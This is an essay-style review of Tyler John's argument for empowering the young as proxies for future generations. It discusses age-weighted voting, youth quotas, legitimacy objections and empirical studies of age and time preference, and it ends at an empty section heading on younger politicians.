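# Tyler John on Empowering the Young as Proxies for Future Generations

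## The argument for giving the young more political power

In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* (2023), the political philosopher Tyler M. John asks whether states would take better care of future generations if young people had more political power. He thinks giving the young extra votes or legislative seats would probably do little, because researchers have found no stable link between a person's age and support for policies that pay off late. He sees more promise in a youth assembly whose members would receive a reward decades later if their advice turned out well, though he grants that further experiments could strengthen or weaken the case for it.

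John's essay is chapter 10 of *Ageing without Ageism?*, a collection that Greg Bognar and Axel Gosseries edited for Oxford University Press. In a review also titled *Ageing Without Ageism?*, Kanav Sahgal (2024) places the chapter among the policy essays in the book's second half, alongside one on whether children should vote and another comparing voting rights with driving rights.

By then, John had worked on institutions for future generations for some years. In a 2020 talk, *Representing future generations*, he listed about 40 mechanisms for making states less short-sighted, and he already called the influence of elderly citizens an "extremely unclear" cause of the problem. He makes the same two-part case about youth in the second chapter of his Rutgers University doctoral dissertation, *Chronopolitanism* (2022). He and the philosopher William MacAskill also wrote *Longtermist institutional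 reform* (2020), a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in July 2025.

### Political short-termism and its costs

John wants to reduce political short-termism, which means giving near-term benefits too much priority over later ones in public decisions. A government does this when it refuses to impose a burden now, such as a higher tax, a benefit cut or a new regulation, that would produce a larger benefit later. According to John and MacAskill, elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead, and estimates of a law's cost typically cover between a few years and a decade. John accepts that some priority for the present is reasonable, because later generations will probably be richer, which may justify borrowing from them to deal with urgent problems.

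He names three causes in particular: time preference, cognitive bias and re-election incentives. Pure time preference is impatience, or valuing a good less merely because it comes later. Cognitive biases distort people's judgement of the future. People react more strongly to vivid dangers than to abstract trends, and they overrate their ability to control risks. John and MacAskill suggest that decision-makers may have assumed the new coronavirus would resemble SARS and MERS, which they remembered, even though they could have used the new virus's own rate of spread and fatality rate. Re-election incentives affect even politicians who are neither impatient nor confused. A politician who faces an election in three years gains by delivering visible benefits before the vote and delaying costs until after it. Budget rules that count only the next few years encourage the same behaviour.

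John and MacAskill add a cause that involves no error. Distant benefits are less certain than near ones, since forecasts fail and a later government may cancel what an earlier one began, so it is rational to give them less weight. This limits what a transfer of power to the young could achieve, because a voter of 25 knows no more about the 2060s than a voter of 75, and a legislator of 30 faces the next election just as soon as a colleague of 70. The transfer might still change motivation, since people favour themselves, their families and their friends, and the young expect to be alive for longer.

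The total harm is hard to measure, so John works from particular cases. On disasters, he cites a 2009 study by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra and a 2017 report by the Multihazard Mitigation Council, an American body, as evidence that money spent on preparation brings between 6 and 15 times as much benefit as the same sum spent on relief. He also quotes a 2015 estimate by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction that spending $6 billion a year on managing disaster risk would avoid $360 billion of losses over 15 years. That is $4 saved for each dollar spent. On climate change, he relies on the US Council of Economic Advisers, which calculated in 2014 that each decade of delay raises the net cost of mitigation by about 40 per cent on average, a rate at which two decades of delay would nearly double the cost.

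Governments are evidently missing out on large gains. It is unclear how much of the loss they would recover by looking further ahead, because John himself says that poor coordination between countries makes the losses worse, and none of these estimates connects the losses to the age of voters. The periods involved are also fairly short. Flood defences that pay for themselves within 15 years benefit most of the people who voted on them, including many who had already retired. Such figures support planning over decades, but they are much weaker evidence of what a state owes to people who will live centuries from now.

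Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. John and MacAskill reason that future people matter as much as present ones and will very probably outnumber them by thousands or millions to one, so anything that puts civilization on a better path has tremendous moral importance. John begins his chapter with a similar claim, but his objection to short-termism does not depend on it, because short-sighted government also fails the many living citizens who have most of their lives ahead of them.

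### The argument in five steps

The case for empowering the young starts from life expectancy. John calls it "the common view" and cites a 1998 article by the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs for it. Laid out in order, it runs:

1. Young people can expect to live longer than old people.
2. Their preferences therefore reach further into the future.
3. They vote, and govern, on those preferences.
4. Shifting power towards them therefore lengthens the time horizon of the state.
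5. A longer horizon benefits people not yet born.

Young people have more years left to live, on average, than older people, and nobody disputes this. If two people both live to 85, the one who is 25 today has sixty years left and the one who is 75 has ten. The argument is that young people's preferences are more focused on the future because they have more at stake in it. They have more years of well-being ahead of them, younger friends and relatives, and more personal goals still to pursue.

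But people with a stake in the future don't necessarily care about it. A student may have a great deal at stake in the 2080s and never think about them, while a grandparent may care intensely about a decade that only the grandchildren will see. In *Can Youth Quotas help avoid Future Disasters?*, Ivo Wallimann-Helmer argues that human beings in general favour immediate gains over distant ones, so it is implausible that the young will do better than the old. His argument is not conclusive, because a tendency that everyone shares can still be stronger in some people than in others, but it does put the burden of proof on those who expect a difference.

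Step 3 moves from private preferences to public behaviour. It requires voters and politicians to be, in John's words, "at least somewhat rational in acting on their preferences". It also requires that far-sighted preferences, rather than party loyalty or worry about this year's rent, determine how people vote. Someone who saves for retirement can still vote, for example, for a government that lets the flood defences decay.

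The fourth step requires only a modest reduction in short-termism, which John allows would be morally urgent because the harm from short-termism is so large. The argument could therefore succeed even if the young are only slightly less short-termist than the old, provided that the difference is real and the shift of power is big enough to change some decisions. John still rejects the argument, because the evidence on preferences and voting is mixed and the age effects that researchers do find are small.

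### Two claims inside the word "proxy"

John scrutinizes the last step, from a longer horizon to benefits for the unborn, less than the others. Unlike them, it raises the question of who can represent people who do not yet exist. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out in *Enfranchising the future*, a 2019 survey of ways to represent future people in climate policy, that such people cannot appoint a representative or dismiss a bad one. On one theory the survey covers, a person can represent others without being appointed, by sharing interests with them, and the young seem natural candidates on that basis.

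To call the young proxies for future generations, however, is to claim both that young people look further ahead than old people and that looking several decades ahead serves people who will be born much later. Surveys and voting records can test the first claim, but they cannot establish that a plan made for the next sixty years is good for people living two hundred years from now. The second claim could be false even if every young voter planned carefully.

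Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey resist the suggestion that representing today's young is enough, for two reasons. The first, which they credit to Anja Karnein and Dominic Roser, is that the young may prefer adapting to climate change, which helps soon, over mitigating it, which helps late. Suppose a coastal country can either build a sea wall that will last seventy years or spend the same money on cutting emissions, with most of the benefit arriving in the next century. A prudent 20-year-old who considers only her own whole life will choose the wall. The second reason does not depend on outcomes. On an influential view of democracy, everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect has a right to be included in making it, and policies that happen to suit the unborn would not by themselves satisfy that right.

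On other questions, the interests of the young and the unborn coincide. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in 2050 would be a disaster for someone who is 20 now and could harm everyone born later, so a voter who only wants to reach old age safely has reason to pay for prevention. The young are the best proxies when a danger falls within their own lifetimes and its damage lasts far beyond them. If the harm begins only after they die, a long life expectancy gives them no selfish reason to care.

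John reaches a negative conclusion about whether the young in fact look further ahead, and his positive proposal tries to do without that assumption. If assembly members receive a bonus for results thirty years later, they have a reason to look that far ahead whatever their attitudes were when they joined. Youth then matters chiefly because young members can expect to be alive to enjoy the money. To connect this thirty-year horizon with people born in later centuries, John proposes a chain of assemblies in which each judges an earlier one.

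### The reforms that rest on the argument

John lists four reforms that the argument is meant to support:

- A lower voting age, which the journalist Kelsey Piper has advocated, would bring in voters who are now too young to take part.
- Age-weighted voting, for which John cites Van Parijs and MacAskill, would make a vote count for less as the voter gets older.
- Disenfranchising the elderly, another idea in Van Parijs's 1998 article, would take away their vote altogether.
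- Youth quotas would reserve a share of legislative seats or candidacies for young people.

Changes to the vote depend on young citizens being far-sighted when they vote, while quotas depend on young politicians being far-sighted in office, where they may still answer to a mostly older electorate. All four proposals also raise a question of fairness that the five steps leave open, since most of them treat citizens differently according to age.

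Some people support such reforms for reasons unrelated to future generations. In a footnote, John says that the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure, whose work on quotas he cites, does not accept the argument about longer time horizons. In *Better Procedures for Fairer Outcomes* (2015), Bidadanure defends quotas as a matter of justice between living generations. Young members of parliament, she argues, would push parties to address housing, education and unemployment as young people experience them, and would challenge colleagues who describe the young as lazy. She gives the example of France, which long denied its minimum income to citizens under 25. Having young members would also symbolize that young citizens are the political equals of everyone else.

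In *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*, the historian David Klemperer discusses a more recent proposal with a similar motive. Samuel Moyn, an American intellectual historian, has called for extra votes that either young adults or the parents of children would cast, because he worries that older Americans vote at far higher rates than younger ones. Klemperer sees the same gap in Britain, where the polling firm Ipsos estimated that people aged 65 and over were almost twice as likely as those under 25 to have voted in the 2024 general election. He would close the gap with compulsory voting instead.

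Neither Bidadanure's argument nor Moyn's depends on the young being unusually far-sighted, so John's evidence doesn't undermine either. For the same reason, a parliament that gives young renters a fairer hearing may do nothing for people born in 2150.

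## Extra votes and reserved seats, and whether they are fair

### Weighting votes by age

MacAskill set out a detailed scheme for age-weighted voting in a 2019 forum post, *Age-Weighted Voting*. He presented it as worth thinking about but said it would need much more investigation before he would endorse it. The weights very roughly follow remaining life expectancy. Votes from people aged 18 to 27 would have a weight of 6, and the weight would drop by one every ten years until it reached 1 at age 68.

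The effect is easiest to see in an imaginary electorate in which the six age bands are the same size and everyone votes. One voter from each band makes a total weight of 21, which the bands share as follows:

| Age | Weight | Share of the total vote |
|---|---|---|
| 18–27 | 6 | 29% |
| 28–37 | 5 | 24% |
| 38–47 | 4 | 19% |
| 48–57 | 3 | 14% |
| 58–67 | 2 | 10% |
| 68 and over | 1 | 5% |

With equal votes, the median voter in this electorate, who has half the voting power on either side, would be about 48. With the weights, the two youngest bands hold 11 of the 21 units, so the median falls to about 37. Real American voters are older, and MacAskill reports that his weights would lower their effective median age from 55 to 40. He therefore thinks critics should ask whether 40-year-olds decide better than 55-year-olds, rather than whether 20-year-olds decide better than 60-year-olds.

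John uses the median voter theorem to predict how the change would affect policy. Under the theorem, if opinions lie along a single line and each voter prefers the option nearest their own view, the middle voter's favourite beats any other option. That voter has the median opinion, not necessarily the median age, so lowering the median age by 15 years changes long-term policy only if opinions about it differ between age groups. One reader objected under the post that politicians would try to win over young voters, whose votes would count for more, with offers such as cancelling student debt. That would please many of them without making anyone care more about the long term.

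### Van Parijs on the votes of the elderly

Van Parijs, whom John cites for two of the four reforms, was testing such ideas more than campaigning for them. *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (Van Parijs, 1998) begins with a 1970 magazine article by Douglas J. Stewart, who wanted everyone to lose the vote at retirement or at 70, whichever came first. Van Parijs then asks what reformers should do if they care only about justice between generations and are willing to redesign democracy to achieve it.

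He assumes that each generation must leave the next at least as well off per head, and that rich countries are on course to break this rule through environmental damage and the rising cost of pensions and medical care. He argues that elections are unlikely to correct this because voters partly follow their own interests and the electorate is ageing. The median age of eligible voters in Belgium was about 41 in 1980 and 45 when he wrote, and forecasters expected it to reach 56 by 2050. Older people also vote at higher rates, so the median age of actual voters is even higher.

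One remedy Van Parijs considers gives each citizen a vote, plus another for every 25 years of remaining life expectancy. On American figures from the 1990s, a person would have three votes at 18, two from about 27 and one from about 55. But women live longer than men, so they would keep their extra votes for longer. Black American men had only 50 years left, on average, at 16, so by voting age they would already have too few years left for a third vote. The scheme would give people fewer votes because inequality had shortened their lives. Van Parijs calls this unacceptable and concludes that any weights must fall with age at the same pace for everyone, whatever their race, sex or education.

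By the end of the article, he describes disenfranchising the elderly as "definitely a bad idea". A new majority of younger voters might treat the old unjustly in turn, and constitutional rules are slow to reverse. He concludes that no distribution of votes can replace an active sense of justice among citizens and politicians. He is more confident about letting younger people vote and requiring governments to hear from an official guardian of future generations.

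### Reserved seats and a lower voting age

Youth quotas change who may sit in parliament but leave each citizen's vote equal. John cites Michael K. MacKenzie as well as Bidadanure on this reform. A quota for candidates is weaker than one for seats, because a party can put its young candidates where they are likely to lose.

Van Parijs objects that quotas don't address the real problem, which is that politicians of any age must promise what an ageing electorate wants if they are to win. He allows that young members might help indirectly by encouraging more young people to vote. His objection is weaker if young voters elect the young members separately, because those members would answer only to the young. He considers a stronger version of that design, in which some long-term laws would need a majority among the representatives of the young as well as in the whole parliament. This would give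 a minority a veto, so it raises the same question of fairness as extra votes.

Some of these reforms already exist. Uganda reserves five parliamentary seats for young people and Rwanda reserves two. Austria has let 16-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007, as Tremmel and Wilhelm note in a chapter on voting ages, and Malta followed in 2018. In July 2025, the British government announced it would lower the voting age to 16 for all UK elections. A lower voting age adds voters without making anyone's vote count more than another's, which makes it much easier to defend than MacAskill's weights.

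### The objection from legitimacy

If a 25-year-old's vote counts six times as much as a 70-year-old's, the young have a kind of power over the old. The old could then question the state's legitimacy, meaning its moral standing to make decisions that bind them. John agrees that there are strong reasons against giving some citizens more formal power than others, but he doesn't think these reasons rule out age-weighted voting. He notes that Karnein and Roser disagree.

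Klemperer makes a similar objection to Moyn's proposal of extra votes, which he sees as a return to plural voting, in which some citizens cast more ballots than others. British graduates and some business owners had extra votes until 1950, and John Stuart Mill wanted to distribute votes according to intellect, judged mainly by profession. Klemperer thinks such systems rank citizens instead of treating them as equals, and turn elections into a way to engineer outcomes. Moyn thinks the present system is already skewed. In a podcast interview, *Samuel Moyn on Why Old People Are Ruining America*, he tells the political scientist Yascha Mounk that voters only express their preferences within a system. He points to the advantages of incumbents and to campaign donors whose median age is over 60.

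John's first reply to the objection is close to Moyn's view. Where the old hold more informal power, such as wealth and social influence, extra votes for the young could make the political system as a whole more equal. Poama and Volacu (2023), in *Too old to vote?*, quote the writer Astra Taylor's claim that Americans aged 65 and over are more than three times as likely as those under 30 to make political donations. But age is a crude measure of influence. Weighting votes by age would give a rich heir of 25 more voting power than a poor pensioner who has never made a political donation. If the problem is money, limits on donations would address it more directly.

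The same reasoning can favour the old. In *The Voting Rights of Senior Citizens*, Bengtson and Albertsen argue that if democracy matters because it lets people relate to one another as equals, this could support giving older people more voting weight than younger people in a society that treats the old as inferiors. John's reply therefore depends on which group is dominant in a particular country, and it cannot justify using the same weights everywhere.

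John also borrows MacAskill's reply that everyone is young once. Each person's vote would count for more early in life and less later, so total voting power would be equal across whole lives. MacAskill adds that the present system gives fewer votes to people who die young, and that his weights would partly make up for this. The arithmetic supports him. Under the present system, someone who dies on their 38th birthday gets a third as many voting years as someone who dies at 78. Under his weights, they would get slightly over half as much total voting power. Some inequality would remain, because lifetime power would be equal only among people who lived equally long.

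The reply also fails for people who are past their youth when the system changes. Suppose the imaginary electorate with six equal bands adopts the weights overnight. A woman who turns 48 that day has had an ordinary vote for thirty years. Over the next three decades her vote will have weights of 3, 2 and 1, while the average is 3.5. If she lives to 78, she will have had about 79 per cent of the lifetime power that equal votes would have given her. Someone who turns 68 that day and also lives to 78 will have had about 88 per cent. The middle-aged lose most because they were too old to get the above-average weights and will spend the rest of their lives with below-average ones.

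MacAskill suggests two ways to make the change easier. One is to phase in the weights so that nobody ever has less voting power than they would have otherwise. This could protect the number of votes a person holds but not their share of the total, since extra votes for some voters reduce everyone else's share. The other is to wait twenty years before the weights apply, so that older voters have little to lose by agreeing. The delay might win their support, but it would shift the loss to younger people. Someone who is 28 today would be 48 when the weights took effect and would be the worst off.

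Even if everyone had equal voting power over a lifetime, weighting votes by age might not be fair. A society in which everyone spent their twenties as a master and their seventies as a servant would treat whole lives equally but still be objectionable. A lighter vote is far milder than servitude, but the comparison shows that taking turns doesn't make every inequality acceptable. Lifetime equality also gives no reason to favour the young, because heavier votes for the old would satisfy it just as well.

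John next replies that people who are not yet born will live under our laws and with the effects of our decisions, but have no say in either. Giving them a voice by proxy may therefore make a system more legitimate, even if it requires treating living voters unequally. This reply works only if the young would act as proxies. John himself doubts that they would, and if he is right, the reply does little to defend the reforms.

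The young might even be worse proxies than the old on some questions. Van Parijs credits the philosopher Andrew Williams with the point that elderly people have less to gain from a wasteful way of life that harms later generations, so they may find it easier to be impartial about ending it. MacAskill mentions a similar suggestion by Christian Tarsney, that a person voting on their deathbed would have only moral concerns to guide them.

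In a footnote, John says that some legitimacy can be given up for other values. Most constitutions stop majorities from overriding basic rights, and few people object because this prevents serious wrongs. A less equal voting system might also be justified if its benefits were large enough and there was no better way to get them. But basic rights protect every citizen equally, while weighting votes by age gives some groups more power than others, so the benefits would have to be substantial. John expects the benefits of extra votes to be small. Compulsory voting, which Klemperer prefers, would also increase the influence of the young while keeping votes equal.

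### Votes in proportion to what is at stake

In *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, Angell (2024) defends age-weighted voting without claiming that it would produce better policy. Angell starts from the all-affected principle, which gives people a say in decisions that affect their interests, and thinks the size of the say should match the size of the stake. If five friends are choosing a film, and romantic comedies give one of them nightmares for days, it seems fair for her vote to count for more.

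The usual answer is that stakes in a general election are roughly equal, because laws on taxes, schools and health care affect everyone's interests together. Angell accepts this but adds that stakes also depend on how long a voter will live with the results. A voter who dies halfway through a four-year parliament lives under its decisions for only two years. Parliaments also make choices that later parliaments find hard to reverse, and the Brexit referendum shows how much one decision can constrain later ones. A 25-year-old will probably live with such effects for decades, much longer than an 80-year-old. Angell concludes that voting power should shrink gradually with age and that the voting age should fall, probably to 15 or lower, so the youngest voters' votes would count most.

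Some egalitarians insist that everyone should have the same total voting power over a lifetime. To show that his proposal can largely satisfy them, Angell imagines two citizens, Art and Bart, who are born at the same time and receive 100 votes each. Art lives through five elections and Bart through four. If every election matters equally to them, each man spreads his votes evenly. If early elections matter more, because their effects last into later parliaments, each man's votes decline:

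| Election | Art, even stakes | Bart, even stakes | Art, declining stakes | Bart, declining stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 33.33 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 26.67 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 13.33 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | – | 6.67 | – |

Each man's votes decline in proportion to the number of parliaments he still has ahead of him, so Art's are in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1 and Bart's 4:3:2:1. Both men end with 100 votes in total, whereas equal voting would give Art five and Bart four. On this measure, age-weighting is more equal than one person, one vote.

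The example also shows that the two principles conflict. Votes in proportion to stakes would give Art more votes than Bart in the first election, because Art will live under five parliaments rather than four. Yet Bart gets 40 votes and Art about 33, because equal lifetime totals favour the person who will die sooner. Angell acknowledges that supporters of the all-affected principle disagree about whether to require equal totals. In practice, nobody knows which voters will live longer, and a state that guessed from group averages would face the problem that Van Parijs found with race.

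Bengtson and Albertsen reach a conclusion close to Angell's. They find that the all-affected principle supports giving less weight to the votes of most people aged 70 and over in most decisions, but that taking their vote away would be undemocratic because they still have interests to protect. The argument for less weight depends on how long decisions last. If laws lasted only two years on average, most 70-year-olds would live under them for as long as everyone else, and this argument would no longer apply.

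They also answer the worry that unequal votes rank people by worth. Bengtson had argued in an earlier paper that giving your only candy bar to a diabetic with low blood sugar, and none to a healthy child, doesn't treat the child as inferior. Similarly, giving more voting weight to people with more at stake doesn't treat the others as inferior. This meets part of Klemperer's objection, since Mill's extra votes did imply that some people were better judges than others. But it may not be much comfort to the people who lose votes. According to Angell, the philosopher Axel Gosseries thinks that giving the elderly lighter votes would threaten their self-respect. Angell replies that equal votes may threaten the self-respect of the young, who have more at stake and no more power. Gosseries examined two arguments for such weights in *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?* (2022) and found neither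 conclusive.

Poama and Volacu oppose age-weighting on democratic grounds. They understand political equality as an equal opportunity to influence elections, because they think this version is the most favourable to complaints about older voters, but they conclude that even this version cannot justify taking the vote from the old. They argue that reducing the weight of older people's votes also fails, because nobody can work out how large the reduction should be, and because equal influence would sometimes require giving those votes more weight.

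Their reason for the second claim is that elections are reversible. A 30-year-old who dislikes the result will have many chances to help overturn it, but an 85-year-old may have none. Angell doubts that a person's last election deserves extra weight, and adds a third man, Cart, to the example. Art dies at the end of a four-year parliament, and Cart dies four weeks into the next one. If people got a bonus in their last election, Art would get it in the first election and Cart in the second, even though the first also affects nearly all of Cart's remaining life. This is a good objection to a bonus for the last election as such, but it is less effective against the broader worry that old people have fewer chances to undo a mistake.

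Angell has no comparable answer to the problem of choosing the weights, and deliberately leaves the rate of decline open. Existing proposals differ widely. Under MacAskill's scheme, a 68-year-old's vote has a sixth of the weight of an 18-year-old's. Under Van Parijs's simple version of life-expectancy voting, it has a third. Another proposal he reports starts at 2 and falls by 1 per cent a year, which would leave a 68-year-old with at least half. Angell's argument supports some decline with age, but it can't establish which of these is fair, and a legislature would be strongly tempted to choose the weights that suited its own voters.

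John's evidence about the attitudes of the young does not undermine Angell's argument. On Angell's view, young people deserve more voting power because they will live with the results for longer, whether or not they plan ahead. A 20-year-old who votes for cheaper concert tickets has the same claim to extra voting power as one who votes for flood defences. But the argument therefore offers little to people who are not yet born. Today's decisions may affect them for their whole lives, yet young people would hold the extra voting power and be free to use it for themselves.

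## Whether younger people support longer-term policy

Whether young voters would act as proxies depends on what they want. John looks for evidence in studies of how patient people are with their own money and studies of the policies they support.

### Patience with one's own money

Researchers measure patience with a subjective discount rate, which is how quickly a good loses value to a person as the wait for it grows. They might offer someone £100 today or £105 in a year, then raise the later sum until she agrees to wait. If she switches at £120, that sum in a year is worth £100 to her now, so her discount rate is 20 per cent a year. Researchers repeat the exercise with other delays and often fit the results to the curve V = A / (1 + kD), where A is the later sum, D is the delay and V is what the sum is worth today. A higher k means less patience.

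The argument for empowering the young implies that people discount the future more as they age, since they are more likely to die before receiving a delayed benefit. Some economists instead expect a U-shape, with discounting lowest in mid-life. They reason that the youngest adults lack self-control, people in mid-life have children whose futures they care about, and the old have few years left. John points out that this pattern would be a reason to empower the middle-aged.

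John finds no consistent relation between age and discounting. He counts five studies in which discounting rises with age, six in which it falls and three that found no relation. The results stay mixed when he drops the small samples or keeps only the American ones. He misclassifies at least one study. He lists Green, Fry and Myerson (1994), *Discounting of Delayed Rewards*, among the five, but it found the highest rate of discounting in children and the lowest in older adults. He also counts a Danish study by Glenn Harrison and colleagues among the six, although the review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* says its lowest rates were among people aged 41 to 50, so neither correction strengthens the case that younger people discount less.

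John's main caveat is that many of these studies used delays of less than a year, over which the risk of dying hardly matters. MacAskill had made the same reply under *Age-Weighted Voting*, when a reader cited research suggesting that older people are more patient. He wrote that choices over delays of 90 days or six months are weak evidence about political decisions that play out over decades. He would readily believe that a 21-year-old is worse than a 60-year-old at waiting a month for $10, but he would bet that the 21-year-old is more likely to prefer $100 in forty years to $10 next month. The relevant comparison for his weights is between ages 40 and 55, a much narrower gap.

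Only three of John's studies used delays of ten years or more, and he sees no clear pattern in them. He counts all three as finding that discounting rises with age, which would favour MacAskill, but the one by Green and colleagues should count the other way, making it two to one. More recently, Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, asked 461 American adults aged 18 to 96 about delays from six months to ten years and found that older participants discounted less steeply, which counts against MacAskill. Ten years is still far short of forty, and most 60-year-olds can expect to live another ten, so none of these studies really tests MacAskill's claim.

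Counting studies is also a poor way to combine them. It gives a study of 50 people the same weight as a study of 5,000 and ignores how big each difference was. A small study that misses statistical significance is counted as "no relation", when it may have had too few participants to detect one. A meta-analysis avoids this by converting every result to a common scale, usually a correlation between −1 and 1, and taking an average that gives more weight to the more precise results.

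Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal discounting across adulthood*, pooled 37 studies with 104,737 participants. They found a correlation of −0.068 between age and discounting, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.170 to 0.035. The minus sign means that older people were slightly more patient, but the interval includes zero. The length of the delay, from days to years, made no difference. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aging and Economic Preferences*, used a somewhat larger pool and found a correlation of −0.04, with an interval that just excludes zero. They still call the effect trivial, because they treat 0.1 as the smallest correlation of practical importance. A correlation of −0.04 means that age accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in patience.

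Even if the average effect of age is near zero, patience could still rise and then fall over a lifetime. The meta-analysis *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (2023), which covers 178 results and ages from about 7 to 83, points to a U-shaped curve in discounting, with people around 50 the most patient. Seaman and colleagues found little sign of a U-shape in the 12 data sets where they could examine individual adults, so the curve may be partly due to the inclusion of children. If the curve is real, it counts against MacAskill's weights, because 55 is closer to the most patient age than 40 is.

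People's patience in private decisions may not predict their political views well. John cites research on the vote–buy gap, in which people vote to ban products they regularly buy, and support taxes for green energy without buying it for their own homes. Researchers disagree about how closely patience and policy views are related. Gazmararian (2024) reports in *Valuing the Future* that early surveys found little connection, while newer ones find that patient people favour more spending on disaster preparedness but not always more action on climate change.

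### How people vote in referendums

The best evidence for the common view comes from Switzerland, where interviewers telephone about a thousand eligible voters after each national referendum. Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller (2018), in *The Generation Gap in Direct Democracy*, used these surveys to study 305 referendums held between 1981 and 2017. After controlling for other voter characteristics, they found that a 20-year-old was about ten percentage points more likely than an 80-year-old to take the environmental side. John gives the figure as "10 per cent", which is easy to misread as a relative difference; the relative gap is 18 per cent.

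The gap was wider, at more than 15 points, on questions that set young people's interests against those of the elderly, such as family allowances and unemployment benefits. John sets these results aside because they concern who benefits now, and only conflict over when the benefits come bears on short-termism. A worker who votes for higher unemployment benefits may be thinking about losing her job next spring. The Swiss finding that younger voters were keener on a lower retirement age strongly supports him, since a lower age suits people still at work but leaves later taxpayers with a larger pension bill.

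John may define long-term policy too narrowly when he treats transport as a question of who benefits now. In *Direct democracy and intergenerational conflicts in ageing societies* (2020), Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Steenbeck mainly study Stuttgart 21, a huge German railway project with heavy costs at the start and benefits spread over decades. Support for it fell with age. They also review other referendums, 82 in all by John's count, and conclude that this is the usual pattern for projects that cost money early and bring benefits late. John replies that the international results on environmental laws in particular are ambiguous. The Swiss results are patchy too. Of the 48 referendums in the environmental group, 25 were about greener transport, and the age trend in those was unclear.

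A difference between age groups can also be a cohort effect, meaning it comes from when people were born rather than how old they are. Nobody can tell the two apart from a single referendum. Ahlfeldt and his co-authors had 36 years of votes, so they could rank the birth cohorts from left to right in each period and see whether a cohort moved along the ranking as it aged. Each cohort would move one place a year if age explained everything and stay in place if age explained nothing. On average, cohorts moved 0.62 places a year towards the right, so ageing seems to change how people vote.

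But when people were born also mattered. At any age, the baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, were more inclined to protect the environment than the generations before or after them. A reform that shifts power to the young would have favoured this greener generation in 1980 but would shift power away from it today.

These age differences have had a small practical effect. Ahlfeldt and colleagues estimate that at least five of the 97 Swiss referendums held since 2004 would have gone the other way if the electorate had kept its 1981 age profile. MacAskill's weights would lower the median voter's age by 15 years, from 55 to 40. If the ten-point Swiss gap were spread evenly between ages 20 and 80, that drop would shift an environmental vote by two and a half points. The effect may be smaller, because Swiss attitudes shift most sharply around 60, which is above both median ages.

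### Experiments that change only the delay

Referendums on a carbon tax and on pensions differ in many ways besides timing, but experimenters can vary the timing and hold the rest fixed. In the study that John relies on most, Alan Jacobs and J. Scott Matthews (2012) asked 1,213 American adults to vote on an imaginary reform of Social Security, the public pension system. The reform would raise taxes and cut benefits for a period to prevent much larger tax increases and cuts afterwards. The period was five years for some participants and forty for others, long enough that few retired people would live to see the gain.

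Jacobs and Matthews found no discernible effect of age, although the forty-year version should have put off the old far more than the young if lifetime self-interest drove opinion. People gave less support to distant benefits mainly because they weren't sure that the reform would work or that later politicians would stick to it. *When do You Want It?* (Rapeli and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up in which Jacobs and Matthews varied which institution was in charge. Long-term policies won more support when people trusted that institution.

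Christensen and Rapeli (2021), in *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, ran a similar test in Finland, with benefits arriving anywhere from the next two years to 20 or 30 years away. Participants only slightly preferred earlier benefits. Age made no difference to how much the delay bothered them. Neither did political trust, which casts some doubt on Jacobs and Matthews's explanation. More educated people were more willing to choose distant benefits.

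Both experiments compare the old with the young. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, examined the mechanism itself by testing whether people of any age care especially about living to see the benefit. He recruited 2,405 people in Britain in three age groups and showed each person eight pairs of policies for saving lives. The policies varied randomly in cost, policy area, number of lives saved and the delay before the benefit. Half of the design gave the delay in years. Barnfield matched the delays to the age groups so that everyone could be shown some benefits within their likely lifetime and others after it.

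If people cared mainly about their own lifetimes, support for a policy should drop sharply when its benefit comes after their expected end of life, and change little with further delay. The table shows by how many percentage points the chance of someone choosing a policy fell.

| Age group | Step that crosses the expected end of life | Fall at that step | Fall from 65 to 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
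| 20–34 | 50 to 65 years | 4 | 12 |
| 35–54 | 30 to 50 years | 7 | 10 |
| 55 and over | 10 to 30 years | 10 | 8 |

Support does not drop sharply when the benefit moves beyond respondents' lifetimes. In the youngest group, it barely changed at that point and fell much more with a further delay, when nearly all of them would already be dead. The rows of the third column describe different delays, so they don't show that impatience grows with age. The last column uses the same two dates for everyone, and the fall is largest among the young. Barnfield sees little sign that the age groups differed.

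Barnfield's result counts more strongly against the common view than a weak correlation would, because his participants did not seem to judge policies by whether they would live to see the benefit. They preferred earlier benefits, but they cared more about scale, and would much rather save 100,000 lives in the far future than 500 within their own lifetimes. However, the policies he tested were abstract and saved other people. He allows that lifespan could matter more for policies that affect voters directly, such as pension reform or flood defences.

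### Why climate policy looks different

Barnfield also accepts that there is strong evidence older people support climate policy less, citing a 2018 study by Andor and colleagues. Rapeli and colleagues found a broader difference. They asked 1,906 Finns whether they agreed, for example, that today's voters must accept a lower standard of living if future generations need it. Younger people gave more future-oriented answers, even after allowing for health, education and political trust.

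These findings are compatible with the experiments. Climate policy is tied to political identity, has likely winners and losers, and involves scientific claims that some people reject. Older people may dislike it for any of those reasons without minding the wait for its benefits more than anyone else. The reason might not matter to a reformer who only wants emissions to fall, but it matters a good deal for a permanent change to the constitution. If today's young people are greener because of when they were born, they will probably still be greener at 70, when age-weighted voting would have reduced their influence. Rapeli and colleagues used a survey from a single year, so they cannot tell whether the differences they found are due to age or generation.

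People's concern for the future can also grow after early adulthood. Gazmararian used a survey of the same 9,500 Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014, 187 of whom became parents during that time. Compared with similar people who had no children, the new parents became 4.3 percentage points more likely to support immediate action on climate change. That is nearly half the Swiss gap between ages 20 and 80, though the countries and questions differ. Barnfield found no difference between parents and others in how they treated delay, so this effect may be specific to climate policy. Still, many of the voters who would gain most from age-weighting have not yet had the children who might increase their concern for the future.

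### Younger politicians

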